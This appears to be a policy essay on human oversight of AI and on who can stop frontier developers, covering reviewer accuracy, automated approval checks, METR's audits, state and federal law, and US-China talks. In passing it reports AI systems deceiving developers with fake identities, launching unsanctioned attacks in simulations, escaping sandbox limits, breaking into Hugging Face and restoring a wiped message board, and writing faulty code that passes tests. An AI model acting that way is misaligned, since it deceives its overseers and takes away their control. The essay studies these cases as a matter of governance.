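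Delaying the AI's answer can help somewhat. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its answer before forming their own. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos made people decide first, wait for the AI's advice or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance, though people disliked the ones that worked best. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin proposes that judges write down their reasons before they see a risk score. But the dermatologists also answered first, and many still abandoned a correct answer when a plausible source contradicted it.

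Skill and effort matter too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers oversee a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code which still passed the tests provided. The programmers fixed 28% of these hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, while experience with agents made no difference. Programmers who fixed a fault spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who didn't.

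The programmers' confidence was a poor guide to whether the code was right. In 79% of the failures, the programmer rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. An obvious failure made people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed half of the hidden faults that came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These groups are small, so the figures could easily change in a larger study.

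A second reviewer adds much less if both miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of them. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 with the automated check alone.

### More decisions than anyone can check

Even a perfect reviewer has limited time. An overseer who needs two minutes per decision can check

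8 × 60 ÷ 2 = 240

decisions in an eight-hour day. If the system makes 24,000, she checks 1% of them, and it would take 100 overseers to check them all. There are three main alternatives to reviewing each action.

The first is to review a random sample. If 1% of the system's decisions are wrong, the chance that a sample of 240 contains at least one mistake is

1 − 0.99^240 ≈ 91%

so an overseer who recognizes mistakes would soon learn that there is a problem. But she would correct only about 2 of the day's 240 mistakes. If one decision in 10,000 were wrong, her sample would probably contain no mistakes for weeks. Sampling therefore works best for common mistakes that people can reverse later.

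Alarms direct the overseer to the actions most likely to need her review. Anthropic reported that an early version of its automated check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of overeager ones, though the miss rate was based on only 52 examples. Suppose 24 of the day's 24,000 actions are dangerous. At those rates, the check would flag about 20 of them along with 96 harmless ones. The overseer could review all 116 in just under four hours, but she would never see the other four dangerous actions. At the 8.5% false alarm rate of the check's fast first stage, she would have nearly 69 hours of work.

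When an action raises an alarm, Anthropic's product blocks it and lets the agent look for a safer way. It returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* suggests a similar division of work, in which software handles the clear cases and people decide the uncertain ones.

Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the number of decisions people need to check. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic found that confining its coding agent to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, cut approval requests by 84%. This works only if agents can't get around their limits, and OpenAI's agents got around theirs. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked.

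### When reviewers do add accuracy

People tend to help most when they have information the system lacks. Anthropic says that when its check missed a dangerous action, the check had usually detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to the action. The user is a much better judge of that. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

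Reviewers also do better when software allocates their time. A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening divided about 80,000 women into two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software sorted the mammograms by risk, and one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. According to results published in 2023, radiologists detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.1 in the standard group, and did 44% fewer readings. They were trained specialists doing a narrow task, with a second reader for the riskiest cases, advantages that a tired clerk approving an AI agent's commands doesn't have.

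*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on human oversight consists of theory or artificial checking tasks, and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in their real jobs.

### A test for oversight duties

Green would require government agencies to publish evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to let the public review that evidence. ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, recommended testing human oversight and not relying on it if it fails to prevent harm or increases it. Laws that require a human overseer should meet the same standard.

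The test could compare the system alone with the system and its overseer. It would use the people who will do the job, at their normal workload, both early and late in a shift. Testers would plant realistic mistakes among ordinary cases, count how many the overseer caught and how many correct decisions she wrongly changed, and record how serious each was. They would need many planted mistakes. An overseer who caught 9 out of 10 might have a true catch rate from about 60% to 98%, while catching 90 out of 100 would narrow the range to about 83% to 94%.

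To pass, the overseer would have to prevent more harm than she caused, by a margin the regulator set in advance for that use. The company would repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the workload. Airports similarly insert fake weapons into the X-ray images that baggage screeners check, which measures the screeners' performance and gives them practice at spotting things they rarely see.

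If an overseer failed, the company would have to give her more time or better evidence, restrict what the system could do, or stop using it for that purpose. It could not keep the system running just because someone was there to take the blame.

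## Can anyone stop a frontier developer today?

If an overseer keeps missing mistakes, her bank can stop using the software. It is less clear who could make a frontier developer stop training or releasing a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test for any company that claims to have such a person. Its answer should contain four things:

- the name of the person who owns the decision, not a committee or a job title
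- the date on which the arrangement took effect, or will
- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
- a stop that someone has used, or has tested while independent observers watched.

A company that has never stopped anything can pass the last part by saying so. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer that admission to a description of a process. They think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, before anyone had to stop anything, is more informative than the number of stops. They don't treat the number of stops as a score, because frequent stops could mean vigilant supervisors or careless work.

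### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a developer can stop itself. The company confirmed the decision on September 28, 2026, having planned to launch the model in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

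The decision to scrap Astra 6.1 seems to have been a real sacrifice. It came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, expects cynics to call it a publicity stunt, but points to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

OpenAI did use this stop, on a known date. The other two parts of the test are harder to satisfy. Jain's explanation of the decision doesn't establish who made it or who could have overruled it. Outsiders also can't learn what score would have been good enough from a statement that a model did poorly on alignment tests.

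The stop was also narrow, since OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the problems. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's tests, so the delay may have led to an improvement.

Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. That same day, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model already on sale, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's previous models. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often seemed to know it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. The decision to hold back one worrying model while selling another was mostly up to OpenAI.

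### Who can overrule the leadership?

A company's board can usually dismiss a chief executive who refuses to stop, but the dismissal may not last. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

Anthropic divides this power between a trust and its seven co-founders. Its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The co-founders, including Dario Amodei, control a single special share with 50.1%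 of the vote on almost everything else. Public investors will get one vote per share but can never outvote the co-founders, according to Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*.

The founders hold their share through a company, and Lichtenberg reports that their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in it for 90 days, so at least five of the seven would have to leave. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they can do that without losing the vote. The trust's power has no end date, but the company can amend it. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. Mowshowitz also considers the trust a good governance body but not one set up for AI safety.

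The trust could elect directors who would dismiss an executive for continuing a dangerous training run. But the trustees would first have to find out about the danger, and the process might take weeks. This power gives the trust useful influence over who leads the company, but it is a poor way to stop something quickly.

Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's structure could protect long-term research from investors who want faster returns, but also leaves a small group in charge of safety and acceptable uses. Whether Anthropic stops when stopping is expensive will depend heavily on what the founders want. According to Mowshowitz, the filing makes clear that Anthropic won't slow development on its own, beyond bringing in embedded evaluators. The filing also describes using AI to build better AI as central to the business, and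 warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The company has about $131 billion on hand and has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, which gives it a strong reason to keep releasing better models.

### What crossing a threshold leads to

In their safety policies, developers set capability thresholds and promise to take more precautions when a model reaches them. In the best-known cases, the developer strengthened its safeguards and then released the model. In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, so it launched the model with tighter security and more filters. OpenAI did much the same with its ChatGPT agent two months later. These precautions were reasonable, but they don't show what either company would do if it had no adequate safeguard to add.

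Anthropic also has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In August 2026 it told the public that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below twofold, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said that exceeding twofold seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speedup.

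METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on November 5, just over 16 weeks after July 15. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

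The threshold therefore did more to prompt disclosure than to slow the developer. Anthropic has since adopted a 14-day wait before using new models in research and delayed its next model's pretraining, but Amodei presents these as voluntary steps toward pacing.

Anthropic can also change the thresholds. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. Such changes can be justified, since early definitions are often poor. But if a company can change a threshold as it gets close to reaching it, the threshold gives others little power to stop the company.

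### When staff disagree

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He said the companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing toward AI that improves itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment testing at Anthropic, stayed, but he publicly put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

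By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

Hubinger's case suggests that at least one senior employee at Anthropic can disagree loudly and keep his job. But all three people were giving warnings, and none could halt a training run by objecting. Someone who resigns to warn the public also loses inside access to what the company does next. A few resignations can't show how often staff raise concerns privately or how often managers listen.

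Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line and nobody may punish them for it. They suggest that AI companies record each challenge before the decision is made, and then record whether managers accepted, overrode or ignored it. An outside supervisor would see the challenger's name, while the public would see only who made the decision. The decision-maker would be judged on whether they had answered the warning, not on how things turned out, because judging outcomes alone could make people avoid difficult decisions.

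California's SB 53 gives special protection to employees who report catastrophic dangers if their job is to assess or manage those risks. That protection might not cover a pretraining researcher like Coxon.

### What METR could see

METR has examined Anthropic several times this year, and its experience shows how much these reviews depend on access. The first was a month-long pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

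In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and poorly worded, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, and it expected Anthropic to correct the public report. The review seems to have improved that report, but Anthropic was already selling the model.

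METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) followed on October 20 with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The internal report also contained examples, missing from the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought. The verdict is more worrying than "low risk" suggests, because a more capable model may follow within months, and the main reason for thinking the risk is low may then no longer hold.

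METR had much more access for the assessment it published in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, and that they held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. According to Brinsa, METR saw internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, but it didn't ask for or receive access to try those models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

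Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them. Their main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times, and other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, so how productive staff feel is a poor measure of the company's overall progress.

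### What METR could publish

METR could reveal that Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence and say which findings depended on it, so readers at least know where the gaps are. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive. That is a fair concern, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it.

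Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, had warned about this problem in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that most of developers' safety claims are too vague to verify. She wants evaluators to investigate open questions, as scientists do, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Rival companies could then copy good practices, outside scientists could reach their own conclusions, and everyone could judge the evaluator's work. When an evaluator publishes only its verdict, it is hard to tell whether it was careful or too friendly to the developer.

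### The first embedded evaluators

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six people from METR got company hardware, a place to work and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic can't veto METR's risk analysis. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Sam Altman has committed OpenAI to embedding evaluators too.

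The arrangement is less than two months old and has little record so far. The November assessment is the best guide to what deep access can achieve, though most of that work was done before the announcement. It gave the public a better estimate than Anthropic's August report had, but slowly. METR's access lasted 78 days, more than five times as long as Anthropic's 14-day wait. The comparison is a little unfair because METR was studying a trend across the whole company, but a thorough review of one model could also easily take longer than two weeks.

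Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervisors have three things the evaluators lack: funding that the bank doesn't control, a series of steps that escalate from a question to an order, and the power to act if the bank ignores them. METR partly meets the first condition by refusing payment, but Anthropic still controls its access. METR lacks the other two. If it found something alarming, it could tell Anthropic's leaders and probably the public, but it couldn't force Anthropic to act.

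Rosenbacke and colleagues would add a veto to the evaluators' contract. A supervisor who doesn't report to the chief executive could forbid a short list of actions, such as starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability, or letting agents operate outside a closed environment. Participating developers would pay into a common fund for this work. New York's banks set a partial precedent when they supervised one another through a private clearing house before the United States had a central bank. But a developer could decline to renew the contract when it expires, so the researchers think a law would have to follow.

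Even a strong legal power may go unused. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its lesser powers, but never its strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

### California's first year

California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, has been in force since January. The state is supposed to check companies' claims about their own precautions, but it isn't fully equipped to do so yet. *Trust but Verify*, a November study by Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment, says California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The study leaves basic questions open, including which companies the policies should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident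 reports.

The state will also have to find people who can do the checking. Since working on the study, one contributor has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, another to Anthropic and a third to OpenAI. Nothing suggests that these moves affected their work, but they show that there are few experts and that the state is competing with AI developers to hire them.

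Companies send their incident reports to the state confidentially, so outsiders can't easily compare what happened with what companies reported. The law requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymized summary each year, starting in 2027. The first summary should give the first official indication of how many incidents companies reported, but an empty one could mean either that little went wrong or that companies decided their incidents fell below the reporting threshold. Auditing a sample of test logs would help distinguish between the two.

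### Seeing, warning and stopping

The people and bodies around a frontier developer have very different powers:

| | What they can see | Whom they can warn | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's leadership | Whatever the company monitors | Anyone | Training, releases and running systems |
| Anthropic's trust | What the company shares with it | The board | Nothing directly, but it can replace most directors |
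| METR at Anthropic | Much of what the company's risk team sees | The company and, subject to redactions, the public | Nothing |
| California, under SB 53 | Published frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports | Legislators and the public | Nothing, though it can seek fines |
| The European Commission | Developers' reports on their models | The developer | A model's availability in the EU |

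This year, outsiders have gained far more ability to see what frontier developers are doing and warn about it than to stop it. The European Commission is the main exception. It can withdraw a model from the European market, but that can't halt a training run in California. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no frontier developer that had said who outside the company could stop any of its work.

### What would prove that a stop works

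A drill could test the technical part. An outside observer would choose a moment without warning the engineers, and the named person would order a group of agents to halt. The observer would time how long it took and check for copies still running. Suppose 1,200 agents each take an action every 30 seconds. If the stop takes ten minutes, they take another

1,200 × 20 = 24,000

actions first. The observer should also come back a week later, since OpenAI's agents replaced their wiped message board within days of the tests restarting.

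A drill can't show that anyone would use the stop when stopping would hurt the company. Showing that would take a real case in which the company's leaders wanted to continue, someone who didn't report to them said no, and the model stayed off until it met a condition set in advance. The evidence would be stronger if a competitor released a similar model in the meantime. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't meet this standard, because no outsider had to overrule the company.

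Such confrontations should be rare if the arrangement works, because a company that expects a "no" will usually fix the problem first. Most of the evidence that it works would therefore come from a record of objections and how the company responded. If embedded evaluators objected to 20 decisions in a year and the company changed eight of them before going ahead, the evaluators would clearly have some influence. If it changed none, the evaluators might have been wrong every time, but outsiders would have good reason to ask why. A developer could publish these numbers without waiting for a law or for its rivals, since they would reveal how it makes decisions, not how to build a better model.

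## Can governments act in time, independently and together?

Outsiders will probably need governments to give them the power to stop a frontier developer. Skeptics doubt that governments can pass laws quickly enough, keep AI companies from shaping those laws to suit themselves, or get rival countries to accept the same limits.

### From proposal to enforceable duty

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them partway through the negotiations. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were then late, and the EU postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems.

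One way to judge a delay like this is to count how many models a developer could release in the meantime. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, five months apart. At that pace, the delays would compare as follows:

| Rules | Proposed | Enforceable | Months | Model releases in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 | 16 |
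| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 | 13 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 4 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 2 |
| China's measures on generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 | 1 |

This is a little unfair to the EU, since developers released models less often in 2021. Some rules also stay useful after new models come out. A duty to report incidents, for instance, stays useful much longer than a list of approved tests.

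SB 53 was quick partly because it requires little more than disclosure. It also built on the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and California took 23 months counting from that bill's introduction. China's regulators were faster still because they could issue the measures without a legislative vote.

Governments can act in days when they already have the power they need. In 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second crash. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Congress had passed the export-control law years earlier. No American agency has a comparable power designed for frontier models, and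 creating one would be slow.

### The fight over state laws

In the United States, much of the delay comes from a dispute over preemption, or whether a national law should override state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. That December, President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and as Parekh notes, Republican and Democratic states both kept legislating.

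*A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* (Frazier, 2025) argues that federal law should preempt state laws on AI development. Developers don't train a separate frontier model for each state, so a California rule about training changes the product everywhere, including in states whose residents had no vote on it. A pig farmer, by contrast, can raise only some animals to California's standards. Frazier would let states regulate how schools, hospitals and police use AI, but leave training and release to the federal government. His draft bill would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, with waivers for some experiments.

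The argument about training is sound, but the moratorium doesn't follow from it. Frazier's draft would immediately stop states from enforcing their rules, whether or not Congress had replaced them. Developers releasing a model every five months could bring out seven in three years with no state rules on how the models were built. The draft would probably have suspended SB 53, although Frazier praises that law for requiring regular reviews of its definitions. A federal minimum would make up for weak state laws without removing strong ones, though it would leave companies with some conflicting requirements.

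Parekh writes that Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms and will take control in January. Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill, and some senators want a special committee on AI. Democratic control makes it much harder for Congress to cancel state AI laws without replacing them. But it doesn't make a strict federal law likely, because Trump could veto one, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. Even if Congress introduced a bill in January 2027 and moved as fast as California did with SB 53, its duties would not start until January 2028.

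For at least the next year, most new legal duties on AI in the United States will probably come from the states. They can act faster than Congress but can't negotiate with China.

### The capture argument

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, thinks the leading companies want regulation because it would protect them from competition. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting startups. Regulatory capture is regulation shaped to serve the companies it is meant to govern. Axios reported that Sacks used the same phrase to describe Amodei's November 2026 plan.

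The usual mechanism is a fixed cost. Suppose a safety assessment costs $10 million a year whoever carries it out. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend

$10 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.02%

of its revenue on it, while a startup with $100 million would spend 10%. The large company might gladly pay if the cost kept the startup out of the market. Frazier adds that companies facing fewer new rivals have less reason to develop technology that would disrupt their own business.

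There is good evidence that regulation can make a market more concentrated. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors, so the vendor market became about 17% more concentrated, at least at first. The law applied to companies of every size.

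Most of the frontier AI proposals wouldn't make small companies pay for assessments. A startup with $100 million in revenue, for example, would be far below the thresholds in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. A company that grew past SB 53's $500 million threshold would face a sudden cost, but a $10 million assessment would take only 2% of its revenue. That might discourage a few companies from growing, but it would do little to protect Anthropic from new competitors.

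Sacks's criticism applies better to the EU's high-risk rules, because many small companies make software for hiring or lending. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying would cost roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth €170,000, or about 4% of its price, plus the cost of any outside check. A study for the Commission estimated that setting up a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 for a company that had none. A startup with one product could not spread that cost over many products, as a large software company could.

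Small companies could also suffer indirectly. If a government blocked the release of a powerful open model, startups that had planned to build on it would have to pay a large developer instead. This is probably the most serious harm the frontier proposals could do to small companies, and exempting small developers wouldn't prevent it.

Another part of the capture argument is that companies propose the thresholds themselves. Anthropic's suggested computing threshold is a tenth of SB 53's. This lower threshold would cover more of Anthropic's own models, so it is hardly an attempt to escape the rules, but it would cover more of its rivals' models too. Capture could also make rules too weak, which people who look only for burdens on startups would miss. A company might accept inspections in return for a federal law that cancelled stricter state requirements, as the leaked Anthropic draft would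 have done in part.

### Can the industry police itself?

The political communication scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also distrusts Amodei's plans, but wants more government. He thinks Amodei sincerely believes the danger is real but puts commercial ambition first. He also thinks a company should not design its own oversight. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, similarly calls for regulation that doesn't leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

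Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluator. Like Rosenbacke and colleagues, Karpf rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, since banks admit them only because the law requires it. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An equally skilled evaluator earning $80,000 alongside those employees would eventually apply for a job at the company. An evaluator who earned as much as they did, with money from the company's investors, would have a different reason to go easy on it. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

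Anthropic's supporters can fairly answer some of this. METR takes no payment from Anthropic and has publicly called the company's evidence inadequate more than once. Karpf wrote in September, before Amodei asked for a law that would let government block training runs, and a company that wanted only to police itself would have little reason to ask for that.

But the reply doesn't answer Karpf's point about enforcement, since METR can look inside Anthropic only while Anthropic allows it. Asking for a law also doesn't guarantee that one will pass. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside his own company. If Amodei were capturing the federal government, he would probably be getting more of what he asks for.

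A government can also lose its independence by wanting its own companies to win. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, quotes Trump telling the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins." The US Atomic Energy Commission had this problem because it both promoted nuclear reactors and regulated their safety, until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. An AI regulator inside a department whose main task is to help American companies sell abroad could face the same conflict, and several bills would give the job to the Commerce Department.

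### When competitors agree to slow down

If government doesn't slow AI down, the companies might try to do it together, but competition law is an obstacle. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The subscribers called the company leaders' public support for a slowdown an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had already asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

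American law forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to release better products more slowly looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output, and safety is a weak defense in court. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The engineers said low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that they couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was unsafe.

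The subscribers may still find it hard to win. They have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and executives who publicly support the same idea haven't necessarily made one. Courts also generally let competitors lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. The legal risk grows as cooperation becomes more specific. In late November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, and Parekh notes that their proposal gave government no role in enforcement. If the companies agreed to adopt such limits, they would come much closer to breaking the law than they did by giving speeches.

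The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for companies that want to share test methods or warn each other about incidents. In 2014 the federal antitrust agencies issued similar guidance on sharing information about hacking threats, and companies went on to share it. But if companies agreed to slow AI development together, guidance wouldn't stop their customers from suing without the government and collecting three times their losses.

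A law that required each company to slow down would solve the problem, because they would all be obeying the same rule and wouldn't need to agree with each other. But passing a law would take longer than reaching an agreement between the companies, which is why Amodei wanted the waiver.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by the board (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called the accord "morally binding".

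The voluntary Super Intelligence Accord creates no legal rules, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House is considering giving it legal force. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

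The voluntary AI safety commitments that companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 give some idea of what to expect from later promises. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 of the companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments, and the average score was about half of the available points. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders can't learn much from a promise they can't check.

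The accord could be partly enforceable under existing law. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives its customers, which might include a company that publicly promised independent audits and then skipped them. Karpf cites Lina Khan's view that the commission could already be much more aggressive. But the accord is only one page long, so it would be hard to prove in court that a company had broken it. The White House's December 31 deadline for hiring outside auditors will be a better test, because it is easy to check whether a company has hired one.

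### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have moved further toward cooperating on AI safety in 2026 than many people expected. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported in September that the two countries had proposed a way to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Days later, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the countries agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for such incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical, but the American one says "super intelligence" where the Chinese one says AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

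Neither the United States nor China is legally required to use the channel. Their summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). On November 11, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still hoped to build the channel and compare methods for testing models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

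This isn't especially slow yet. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their nuclear hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and had it working about ten weeks later. But both knew exactly which emergency it was for, and an AI incident can be much less obvious. OpenAI took about a week to work out that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the US government could not have warned anyone during that week, even with a perfect hotline to Beijing.

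A government might also hesitate to report an incident that revealed a weakness or a secret capability, or it might not answer another government's call. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how this would work. The word "major" excludes smaller operations, and a person can be involved without being able to stop anything. Each government is therefore free to decide what it has promised, as with the disputed wording in the UN weapons talks.

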